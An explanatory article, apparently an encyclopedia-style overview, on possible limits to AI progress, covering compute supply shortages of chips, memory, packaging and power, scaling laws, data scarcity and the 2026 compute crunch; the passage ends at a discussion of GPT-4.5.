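# Limits to AI progress: computing supply, returns to scaling, explainability and social resistance

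## AI progress, AI deployment and what each depends on

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems built on large neural networks have improved quickly since the early 2020s, and the companies behind them expect this to continue. People who expect a slowdown give four main reasons. Chips, memory and electric power may run short, preventing developers from adding computing capacity as fast as they have so far. Larger training runs may bring smaller gains. Nobody can fully explain why the systems produce the outputs they do, which may make them harder to improve and make people less willing to rely on them. And the public, workers, local communities and lawmakers may resist AI.

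The main opposing view is that AI has begun to speed up the research that produces better AI, and that this feedback will outweigh the limits. The best evidence for it came in November 2026 from METR, an evaluation group which had studied Claude's developer, Anthropic, from inside the company. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI's contribution to the research and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further speed-up. Outsiders cannot check the finding about bottlenecks, because Anthropic redacted that analysis before publication.

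AI progress is improvement in what AI systems can do, and deployment is their use outside the laboratory. One can slow without the other. For example, a hospital that refuses to install a diagnostic system slows deployment without making the system any less capable.

### How developers build a model

Building an AI model takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. Compute is the computing work that AI developers use or have available. They measure it in arithmetic operations (FLOP, short for floating-point operations) or in the chips that perform them. A model's training compute is the number of operations used to produce it.

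Training begins with pretraining. The developer feeds text and other data to a neural network, which is essentially a very large set of adjustable numbers. The network predicts what comes next, and a program adjusts the numbers to reduce the error. The usual metric for this stage is pretraining loss, and lower is better. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), describes it as a measure of how well the raw model compresses text. Developers plan large runs with scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size, data and training compute.

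The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, a grader (often another program) scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to success. This stage teaches a model to write code and solve science problems, and can make it much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, gives figures for four OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904, and o3 had 0.902. On Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, GPT-4o scored 127, o1 scored 142.5 and o3 scored 149. GPT-4.5 had a clearly better loss than the other three, at 0.876, but scored only 137, below both o1 and o3.

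When the European Union drafted its AI Act, pretraining took 90 to 99 percent of training compute, according to *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, by the research institute Epoch AI. As methods have changed, later stages have come to take a significant share too.

A finished model still uses compute. Each answer or action requires inference compute, and the amount grows when the model reasons at length before answering or works as an agent, taking many steps in a row with tools such as a code editor. Developers also need a large amount of experimental compute, the operations used to look for better methods, apart from the final training run. Outsiders tend to overlook this part. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs took 9.6 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in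 2024. For two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, the figures were 12.3 and 22.6 percent. Final runs probably account for a somewhat higher share of operations than of spending, because they keep chips busier than experiments do. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split roughly equally between research and development and inference for users.

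A single Nvidia H800 chip would need more than 10,000 years to complete a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. This assumes that the chip runs at 30 percent of its peak speed, which Denain and Wu put at about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. They assume that pretraining achieves 15 to 35 percent of the peak. A hundred thousand chips would finish in about 39 days, and renting them would cost roughly $140 million to $280 million at the $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour that Denain and Wu assume. The largest known run, for the model Grok 4, took about 5×10<sup>26</sup> FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate, and training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. However, the size of a training run is an unreliable guide to the model's ability. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10<sup>26</sup>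 FLOP, according to the company's disclosures in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

### Better methods and longer tasks

Algorithmic progress is the development of better methods that reach the same capability with less compute, so a smaller training run can produce a stronger model. A method that halves the compute needed for a given capability has the same effect as doubling the developer's chips. Researchers therefore multiply actual training compute by the efficiency gain to get "effective compute".

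The rate of algorithmic progress is highly uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) collects estimates ranging from 1.1 to 300 times a year. Epoch AI's best guess is about 10 times, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. It suspects that much of the gain comes from better training data, which would make "algorithmic" a somewhat misleading label. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), uses a more cautious estimate of 3 times. Compute per dollar grows about 1.5 times a year and investment about 2.5 times, so the three factors multiply to 11.25, which the report rounds down to a tenfold yearly rise in effective compute. Using Epoch AI's best guess instead of 3 would give a yearly rise of over 37 times.

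Genewein and colleagues leave open how much ability improves as effective compute grows. If each equal step in ability requires multiplying effective compute by the same factor, exponential growth in effective compute produces linear improvement. If ability rises in proportion to effective compute, it grows exponentially as well.

A popular measure of AI progress is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI agent can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR tests this mostly on software tasks. Lee, in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), reports that the time horizon rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, to 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Time horizons are clearly growing, but the latest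 estimates are imprecise. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left little evidence for an upper limit. The usual success rate is also only 50 percent, which Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (2026), calls a low bar for anyone who needs reliable work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), adds that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real research work than on the tests. A 12-hour time horizon therefore applies to tidy, checkable tasks and is a poor estimate of how long an employer could leave an agent to work alone.

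### What feeds progress, and what feeds deployment

The inputs fit together roughly as follows.

```
money + chips + power + permission to build  →  compute

researchers + experimental compute           →  better methods

training compute + better methods + data     →  a more capable model   (PROGRESS)

capable model + inference compute
   + users' trust + public permission        →  AI at work             (DEPLOYMENT)

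AI at work                                   →  revenue  →  money
capable model in the hands of researchers    →  better methods
```

Spending on computing capacity provides usable compute only after a lead time, the time from the decision to build the capacity to its use. A shortage may therefore appear well after the choices that caused it.

AI progress has several inputs, so a change in one of them has a smaller effect on overall progress. *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) estimates that AI lets engineers work about 1.6 times as fast but makes overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. METR's estimate for Anthropic is well above that. The effect shrinks because engineering is only part of the labor, labor is one input to algorithmic progress alongside experimental compute, and algorithmic progress accounts for perhaps 60 to 80 percent of the total. The same reasoning applies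 to shortages. How much a chip shortage would slow progress depends on whether better methods can replace the missing compute, or whether finding those methods itself takes compute.

Two of the four cases for a slowdown, explainability and social resistance, appear in more than one place in the diagram. Explainability is how far people can learn the true reasons for an AI system's output. It affects progress because researchers are more likely to fix a fault they understand, and it affects deployment because a court or a bank may refuse a system whose reasons nobody can check. Social resistance is opposition by the public, workers, professions, local communities or lawmakers that blocks, delays or restricts AI. A town that turns down a data center reduces the compute available, while a union that keeps AI out of a workplace affects deployment directly and progress only indirectly, through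 lost revenue.

The last line of the diagram shows a route that does not involve the public. A laboratory can use a new model for its own research before releasing it to customers, so slow public deployment doesn't necessarily slow the laboratory's progress, at least while investors keep funding it.

### Stopping, slowing and arriving late

"AI will hit a wall" can mean that progress stops, that it slows, or that some milestone comes later than people expected. People often confuse these claims and use evidence for the mildest to support the most dramatic.

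Slower progress and a fixed delay can postpone a milestone by very different amounts, and only a halt in progress prevents AI from ever reaching it. Since the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering) appeared in September 2024, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year, against 6 points for models without such training, according to Epoch AI. Suppose a milestone lies 28 points above today's best model. At 14 points a year, AI reaches it in two years. If progress slows to 6 points a year, the wait is four years and eight months. If progress continues at 14 points a year but every future model arrives six weeks late, the wait is two years and six weeks.

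The six-week figure comes from Anthropic, which said in November 2026 that it had moved the start of its next pretraining run back by at least that much, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment work. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* (2026), a sceptical blog post, objects that nobody outside the company can verify either date. Even if the announcement is accurate, it describes only a delay.

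A limit on one input can slow growth without ending it. Longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and Epoch AI expects that overall growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer. Compute would still grow, and developers could make up some of the loss by using more chips at once. Genewein and colleagues similarly distinguish limits that would cause a plateau of several years or more from frictions that only slow progress, but they decline to say which kind most of the known bottlenecks will turn out to be.

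### A limit on progress and a limit on deployment

The supply of text may limit progress. Models have grown faster than the stock of new writing worth training on. If developers ran out, the next model would be a smaller improvement, but existing models would remain as useful as before. Genewein and colleagues think developers may get around the shortage by using data that models generate in simulations or by working through problems.

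Deployment can be limited even when a capable model exists. Anthropic, for example, held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, according to Tech Trenches.

Some limits slow both AI progress and AI deployment. When chips are scarce, a developer has to choose between running experiments and serving customers, because both use the same machines.

### AI in December 2026

By December 2026 the leading models could complete large projects with little help, but they still fell short on much ordinary office work. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 coordinated over 1,000 subagents for eight days and produced a working operating system. The year's AI results listed by Genewein and colleagues include a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time under an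 outside force, and a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture on the limits of quantum computers. Models did less well on the daily work of a research institute. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave them jobs such as graphic design and planning research projects, and the two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 percent on average. Three weeks later, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested the newer versions and four other models, and none met the standard that Epoch AI sets for its employees. Public models also understate what the most advanced AI can do. Anthropic had three unreleased models, from August, September and November, and 机器之心 reports that the November model scored markedly higher than Fable 5.2 on Anthropic's own measure of overall ability.

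## The case that chips, memory and power will run short

AI developers can raise money for more compute within months, but the factories, data centers and power lines it requires take years to build. This mattered little for a long time, because AI was a small customer that could use other industries' spare capacity. It is now one of the largest customers, so further growth increasingly has to wait for new construction.

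### Chips, memory and packaging

An AI chip starts in a fabrication plant, or fab, which prints circuits onto silicon discs called wafers. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. Its most advanced fabs were already running at full capacity in spring 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *The AI rush is hitting a bottleneck*, and a new one takes two to three years to build. Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* that capacity for the two newest generations of chip was still short in September.

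TSMC could have built more factories. It plans to spend about $55 billion on expansion in 2026, a third more than in 2025, but its capital spending has fallen from around half of sales in 2022 to a third. In Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, Lennart Heim, who researches AI hardware, says chipmakers are cautious because one that builds a factory and can't keep it about 80 percent busy goes bankrupt. Other suppliers have been cautious too. Hindustan Times compared about 50 makers of chips, chipmaking tools, servers and cooling equipment with the five "hyperscalers", the companies that run the largest cloud data centers (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle). Since 2024 the hyperscalers have tripled their capital spending, to more than $750 billion in 2026, while the suppliers have raised theirs by only half.

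The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and feed it data quickly. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron are the three big producers. A new memory plant costs $15 billion to $20 billion and usually takes several years to start production, according to CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem*. Each new generation of HBM also uses larger chips with more metal layers, which a Samsung executive quoted in the Russian news report *Тотальный дефицит памяти продолжится не менее двух лет* (CNews, 2026) calls a physical limit on supply. Samsung has already allocated all of its 2027 output of HBM4, its latest type. It expects the shortage to get worse that year and last into 2028. SK Hynix expects it to last through 2030 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*).

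TechRadar's *RAM 'demand exceeding supply to persist through 2030' warns SK Hynix* (2026) points out that memory makers gain from the belief that the shortage will last, since they want to reassure investors about future profits. Investors are less sure. SK Hynix's shares lost just over half their value between mid-year and late October, on fears that AI spending would slow. *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (Wang, 2026) describes the risk that new factories could push the market into oversupply. A shortage in 2027 is close to certain because customers have already placed the orders, which are much stronger evidence than the forecast for 2030.

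Packaging joins the processor and the memory into one working part. TSMC's version, CoWoS, mounts them side by side on a shared base. Packaging and memory limited the supply of AI chips in 2025. Epoch AI's Venkat Somala (2026) estimated that the four largest AI chip designers used about 90 percent of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM that year, but only about 12 percent of its advanced processor production.

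Packaging is also the easiest of the three to expand. TSMC could package 14,000 to 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* gives an industry estimate of over 106,000 a month for 2026 and 227,000 for 2027. Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia, Chipmakers Face Higher Costs?* (2026) gives over 130,000 for 2026 and 200,000 for 2027. More complicated chips offset part of this gain because they take longer to test. Nvidia is the largest AI chip designer, and its current generation, Blackwell, reportedly takes three to four times as long to test as the previous one. The next may take seven times as long. Packaging tools now take up to eight months to arrive, up from three to six.

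### Buildings and electricity

Finished chips need a data center to run in. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that a large one takes about 24 months from approval to first operation in the United States, 22 in the United Arab Emirates and 42 in Germany. Reaching full capacity takes roughly another year. These are averages for favorable locations, and local campaigns against construction can make the wait longer. In spring 2026, though, chips were a tighter limit than buildings. Ivan Chiam of SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, said there weren't enough chips to fill the data centers then under construction.

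Electricity supply takes longer to expand. The largest planned data centers need several gigawatts each, and one gigawatt is the output of a typical nuclear power plant. The International Energy Agency expects data centers' electricity use to double by 2030, Scientific American reports. In the United States, connecting a new power source to the grid took five years on average in 2023, up from less than two in the early 2000s. Data centers also have to wait for a grid connection. Phillips-Robins and colleagues, drawing partly on the agency's figures, put the wait at one to three years for the United States as a whole, up to seven in Northern Virginia (the country's main data center hub) and up to ten in the Netherlands. Large transformers, which took about a year to arrive before the pandemic, now take more than two years on average and sometimes five.

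Developers can avoid the queue by generating electricity on site, usually from gas. Elon Musk's company xAI uses roughly 460 megawatts of gas turbines at its Colossus data center in Tennessee. Generating on site can save a year or more, but turbines have become scarce too. GE Vernova, one of the largest manufacturers, has sold its entire output through 2028. Phillips-Robins and colleagues regard on-site gas as a stopgap until a site gets a grid connection, and doubt that it can reliably power the largest sites.

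In their financial model, a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data center $543 million of its roughly $10 billion lifetime value, while doubling its electricity price costs $441 million. Developers will therefore pay a large premium for power that is available now, so cheap electricity does little to attract them to a country where the wait for power is long.

### Why larger projects take longer

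Epoch AI uses these waits to argue that growth in compute will slow. Investors do not know how much a much larger computing system would earn, so they won't pay for a thousandfold expansion all at once. They fund a smaller expansion, see what it earns, and then decide about the next. Each expansion is larger than the last and depends on things that take longer to build.

| What mainly limits the expansion | One laboratory's investment in compute | Lead time |
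|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | About 0 years |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 0.5 years |
| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data center or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a fab significantly | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new leading-edge fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

The estimate for a new fab is longer than TSMC's two to three years because it includes time for permits and other work before construction. Across the table, the lead time grows by about a year for every tenfold increase in compute.

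Epoch AI illustrates the effect of longer lead times with OpenAI, which probably had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025. That stock was growing by a factor of about 2.2 a year. At the same pace it would reach $1 trillion around 2030, but with longer lead times it would take until around 2035.

The five-year delay assumes that investors wait for each expansion to finish before funding the next, so each delay pushes back every later expansion. The last expansion's own extra lead time is under two years, because going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes fewer than two tenfold increases and each adds a year.

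A simplified calculation gives about the same answer as Epoch AI's. Suppose OpenAI expands by a factor of 2.2 at each step, and each step would take a year if lead times stayed the same. Five steps bring it to about $770 billion. Each step lengthens the lead time by about four months, because a tenfold expansion adds one year to the lead time and log<sub>10</sub>(2.2) is 0.34. The five steps therefore take 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 months longer than a year, for a total delay of 60 months.

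The result depends heavily on the one-year rule, which is only a rough fit. Later in the same article, Epoch AI gives eight months per tenfold increase and says four is plausible. At four months, OpenAI would reach $1 trillion less than two years late. The argument is also about a laboratory's total compute, so training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two if the laboratory gave them a larger share.

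So far OpenAI has sped up its expansion. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI. One fast year does not refute the argument, because most of the predicted delay comes at larger sizes, where a single laboratory would need new fabs. But it suggests that investors will fund the next expansion before the last has paid off, and the delays accumulate only if investors wait.

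### When budgets stop growing

Vladimir Nesov expects a sharper slowdown for financial reasons. His *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) compares the computing systems used to train the largest models. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 chips. Its site in Abilene, Texas, was due to have 400,000 to 500,000 much faster chips in 2026, with about 160 times the total speed. At that rate, total speed multiplies by 3.55 each year.

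Better chips explain only part of this, because the computing speed that a dollar buys grows by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Larger budgets explain the rest. The Abilene system costs $22 billion to $28 billion. If costs keep rising at the same pace, the equivalent system will cost $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov considers just about plausible, and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov thinks nobody will pay for the 2030 system unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then.

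Once budgets stop growing, training compute would increase only 1.4-fold a year. A tenfold increase, which now takes less than two years, would take almost seven. Nesov describes this as growth that is three to four times slower. Training systems might become 2,000 times faster between 2022 and 2028, but the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

The size of the slowdown is debatable, but none of the following corrections comes close to restoring the current pace. One reader of Nesov's post expected improvements in chip production and design to sustain growth of 1.56 times a year, which would make the slowdown 2.8-fold. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* cites a newer Epoch AI estimate that performance per dollar has risen 49 percent a year since 2023. At that rate a tenfold increase would take just under six years. Nvidia could also cut its prices, but Nesov calculates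 that removing all avoidable profit from chip prices would shorten the wait until 2050 by less than three years.

The timing depends on how much the companies can spend. The $140 billion system looks more affordable than it did in 2025, since it would take less than a fifth of what the five hyperscalers are spending in 2026. The $770 billion system would take roughly all of that spending.

### The shortage of 2026

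Customers began to notice the shortage in spring 2026. In late March heavy users of Claude used up a five-hour allowance in 20 minutes, and Anthropic told subscribers that their sessions would drain faster at busy times. OpenAI abruptly closed Sora, its video generator, to free computing power for other products. In April GitHub, Microsoft's site for sharing code, stopped accepting new subscribers to its programming assistant. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for tokens, the chunks of text that models process, appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them.

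Companies rationed use because flat monthly fees don't work well for AI. Someone who uses a chatbot ten times as much as the next person costs the provider roughly ten times as much, whereas a heavy user of an email service costs little extra. Heim expects providers to raise prices eventually, but in the spring he thought they preferred limits, which let everybody keep some access.

The rental market shows the shortage more clearly. Chips normally lose value as newer ones appear, but in 2026 old chips became more expensive to rent. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports figures from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz for the year to October. Rents rose 160 percent for Nvidia's H200 and 35 percent for the H100, which came out in 2022. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than in January.

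The first sign of relief came in November. Contract prices for renting Nvidia's newest chips, the B300 and GB300, fell 10 percent in a month, according to SemiAnalysis figures in IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'*. Musk replied that only blocks of fewer than about 5,000 chips were getting cheaper, and that his company SpaceX was seeing sharply higher prices for large blocks with fast connections. He gave no price figures. One month of lower prices doesn't show that the shortage is over, and Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026), updated that month, still reports that demand exceeds supply.

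Musk's comments also show how a shortage of chips for serving customers can leave less compute for research. He was looking for chips to run his chatbot, Grok, so that he could use more of his own Colossus 2 data center for training. But in spring 2026 the leading companies were visibly turning customers away, so the shortage limited deployment first. Whether less compute would also slow progress is a separate question.

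### Earlier forecasts of a limit

People have predicted a limit on compute before. *AI and Compute* (2022), a report from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, said the slowdown in compute growth "may have already begun". It gave three reasons: training was expensive, AI chips were in limited supply, and very large models caused congestion between processors. CSET thought developers almost certainly could not overcome all three well enough to sustain the past decade's growth.

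CSET noted that one of the largest models of 2020 used 600,000 times as much compute as a landmark model of 2012, which works out at growth of about 5.3 times a year. Since 2020, the compute used by the largest models has grown fivefold a year, only slightly slower than before.

Spending kept rising because AI began to earn money. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that, at mid-2026 prices, a 100-megawatt data center full of Blackwell chips brings in nearly $200 million a month. The hyperscalers could also draw on debt and the profits of their older businesses. Alphabet, Amazon and Oracle together borrowed more than $100 billion in the first months of 2026. CSET's other two reasons were weaker than they looked, because AI companies could take factory capacity from other buyers and engineers learned to train one model on 100,000 chips at once.

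The failure of this forecast does not mean that the next one will fail too. The largest American technology companies are spending about 2 percent of US GDP on compute in 2026. If that spending keeps tripling every two years, as the hyperscalers' capital spending has since 2024, it will be nine times as large in 2030, or 18 percent of today's GDP. Its growth has to slow before long, even if AI is very profitable.

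Epoch AI made a more detailed forecast in 2024. It estimated the largest training run that each bottleneck would allow by 2030.

| Bottleneck | What one developer could use by 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 2 to 45 gigawatts, spread over several sites | 2×10<sup>28</sup> to 2×10<sup>30</sup> |
| Chips | The equivalent of 20 million to 400 million H100s | 10<sup>29</sup> to 5×10<sup>30</sup> |
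| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6×10<sup>28</sup> to 2×10<sup>32</sup> |
| Latency (delays between steps that must happen in order) | Not a matter of supply | 3×10<sup>30</sup> to 10<sup>32</sup> |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2×10<sup>29</sup> FLOP would probably be possible by 2030, with power the first limit and chips the second. The largest known run, Grok 4's, is about 400 times smaller, so nobody has tested that conclusion yet, but supply has mostly grown faster than Epoch AI assumed.

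Epoch AI expected the power capacity of AI data centers in North America to grow from 3 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to about 30 by 2030, which implies about 9.5 gigawatts at the end of 2026. Outside forecasts now give OpenAI and Anthropic 5 to 6 gigawatts each by then, so the two companies together would exceed Epoch AI's figure for the whole continent, although some of their capacity may be elsewhere. In 2024, TSMC planned to expand its packaging capacity by 60 percent a year through 2026. That would have brought it to about 87,000 wafers a month, well below current estimates.

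Epoch AI seems to have been wrong so far about the order of the shortages. Packaging and memory limited the supply of AI chips in 2025, and in spring 2026 data centers were waiting for chips. Power may still become the main limit later in the decade, because developers have already used the quickest way to bypass the grid and turbine makers' order books are full.

### How far supply can stretch

Critics of the shortage argument reply that determined companies build data centers much faster than the averages suggest, but that speed does not extend to the rest of the supply chain. xAI built the first phase of Colossus in 122 days, when a project of that size typically takes one to two years. OpenAI had the first 147 megawatts of its Abilene site running in thirteen months. But the giant chip factory Musk wants to build, the "Terafab", is unlikely to start production before 2028, even at a fraction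 of its planned size.

More efficient chips have helped more. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* compares all the AI chips sold by the second quarter of 2026 with all those sold by a year earlier. Total raw computing speed grew 2.6 times, but total capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times. Agents keep long documents and histories in memory, so they benefit from chips with more memory and faster connections as well as faster arithmetic. One GB300 has as much capacity to run agents as eight H200s.

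Much of that improvement will not repeat. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian report on the same research, says that the next step, from the GB300 to Nvidia's Vera Rubin chip, should bring only about a 2.2-fold gain. The figures are also theoretical. When Epoch AI tested the GB300 on a real model, Kimi K3, the chip produced about half the predicted output. The measure covers running agents, so it reflects relief for deployment more than for training, which depends more on raw computing speed.

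Vlad Galabov, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, sees the shortage as good news for the industry. In Broadband Breakfast's *AI Compute Shortage Challenges ‘Bubble’ Narrative* (2026), he argues that demand is high because people are using AI, and that companies could earn more if they had more compute. His argument is a reply to people who think AI spending is a bubble. It also partly answers people who expect a slowdown, because supply can grow quickly and still fall short of demand. According to Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024.

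Still, growth in the world's total AI computing capacity seems to have slowed. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimates that it has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, while Li estimates 2.6 times in the latest year. The two measures may not match exactly, but a slowdown makes sense because total capacity cannot keep growing 3.3 times a year when new sales grow only 2.5 times.

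The leading laboratories have not felt this much, because they are taking a larger share of the total. Epoch AI expects OpenAI and Anthropic to have increased their compute about fourfold in 2026. They can't outgrow the world's supply for long. If the world's computing capacity grows 2.6-fold a year and one laboratory's grows fourfold, a laboratory that starts with a tenth of the total would have all of it in a little over five years.

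High prices give suppliers a reason to expand, and long contracts reduce the risk that has made them cautious. Samsung has signed long-term agreements with ten large customers covering 60 to 70 percent of its capacity, and SK Hynix has committed more than half of its output for 2027 and 2028. These contracts mean a memory maker can build a new plant without risking its survival, though the plant will still take several years to start producing.

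## The case that larger training runs bring smaller gains

More compute helps only if developers can turn it into better models. Sceptics accept that a larger training run lowers a model's error, but they argue that each improvement takes far more compute than the last, and that developers have already made most of the ones that require little.

### How error falls as training grows

The best-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), who trained more than 400 models at DeepMind for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. It is usually called the Chinchilla law, after the model they built with it:

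L = E + A/N<sup>a</sup> + B/D<sup>b</sup>

L is the pretraining loss, which is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), and D is the number of tokens in the training text.

E is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model trained on unlimited text, because even that model could not predict text perfectly. A/N<sup>a</sup> is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D<sup>b</sup> is the extra loss from limited text. The constants A and B set how large these terms are, and the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

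Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.0835 + 0.1632, or about 1.937. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so a developer with ten times the compute can multiply both N and D by about 3.16, the even split that Hoffmann and colleagues recommend.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Loss above the floor | Total loss |
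|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9×10<sup>23</sup> | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.247 | 1.937 |
| 5.9×10<sup>24</sup> | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.175 | 1.865 |
| 5.9×10<sup>25</sup> | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.124 | 1.814 |
| 5.9×10<sup>26</sup> | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 0.088 | 1.778 |

The first tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.072, the second by 0.051 and the third by 0.036. The first increase raises the probability that the model typically gives to the right token from 14.4 to 15.5 percent.

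This pattern follows from the exponents, because multiplying N by a given factor always shrinks A/N<sup>a</sup> by the same proportion, however large the model is. The same is true of D and its term. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore removes about 29 percent of the loss above the floor, and a hundredfold increase halves it. If a run costs $1 million, a run with half as much loss above the floor costs $100 million at constant prices, and halving that loss again costs $10 billion.

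The height of the floor is uncertain. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu et al., 2024) refitted the formula to data recovered from the original charts and got a floor of 1.82, which would make the last two rows of the table impossible. The original experiments also used far less compute than today's largest runs, and the constants describe only the methods and data of 2022, so better methods can change them.

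### The limited stock of text

The last row of the table requires 44 trillion tokens, slightly more than the largest training sets developers had disclosed by 2025. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos et al., 2024) estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. It projected that the largest training sets would match that stock between 2026 and 2032.

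Nesov argues in *Slowdown After 2028* that text will run short sooner than the Chinchilla law suggests. Many leading models save compute by using only part of their network for each token, but they need more text for each parameter they use. Nesov estimates that a model using a thirty-second of its network at a time needs 240 tokens per active parameter, compared with about 20 for Chinchilla. A run of 4×10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, which he thought possible in 2026, would need 400 trillion tokens, and a run of 5×10<sup>28</sup> FLOP in 2028 or 2029 would need 1,400 trillion. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, held about 240 trillion tokens before 2023, including a lot of junk.

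Developers can train a model on the same text more than once. Nesov cites experiments in which using the same text five times worked almost as well as using five times as much new text, and up to 15 repetitions still helped somewhat. Repeating good text also helps more than adding poor text. In one of the experiments, using the better half of a dataset twice beat using the whole dataset once. But these experiments used much smaller datasets than today's. One of Nesov's readers suspects that the largest datasets already repeat the same facts in different words, which would make further repetition less useful.

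The shortage seems less urgent than Nesov expected, because some leading models use much less compute than he assumed. By his formula, a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP needs only about 63 trillion tokens. A developer with 40 trillion could reach that total by using some of them twice. Replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, Nesov guessed that Anthropic's next large pretraining run would take about 1.5×10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, a quarter of what he had expected. He also lowered one of his estimates of tokens per parameter to 60. At that ratio, the run would need about 120 trillion tokens, or 40 trillion used three times. The stock of text would still limit runs ten or a hundred times larger.

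### Running one job on many chips

A large training run also needs tens of thousands of chips to work together, and one failed chip can interrupt all of them. Meta reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that a job on 16,384 chips had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same interruption rate per chip, a job on 100,000 chips would stop about every half hour.

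This has slowed training without seriously limiting it. Meta's chips still spent over 90 percent of the time on useful training because the system saved its progress often and restarted quickly.

Delays in moving data between chips may be harder to fix. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, calculated that in training runs limited to three months, chips would start to spend much of their time waiting for data above about 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP. That is about 20 times the size of Grok 4's run, so nobody has yet had to deal with these delays.

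### The disappointment of GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and said it was probably the largest model in the world. It was expensive to use and did worse than smaller models on many tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released the same week, came close to GPT-4.5 even with its reasoning switched off, although it cost only tens of millions of dollars to train, according to Transformer's *Is AI progress slowing down?* Many people concluded that scaling had stopped working.

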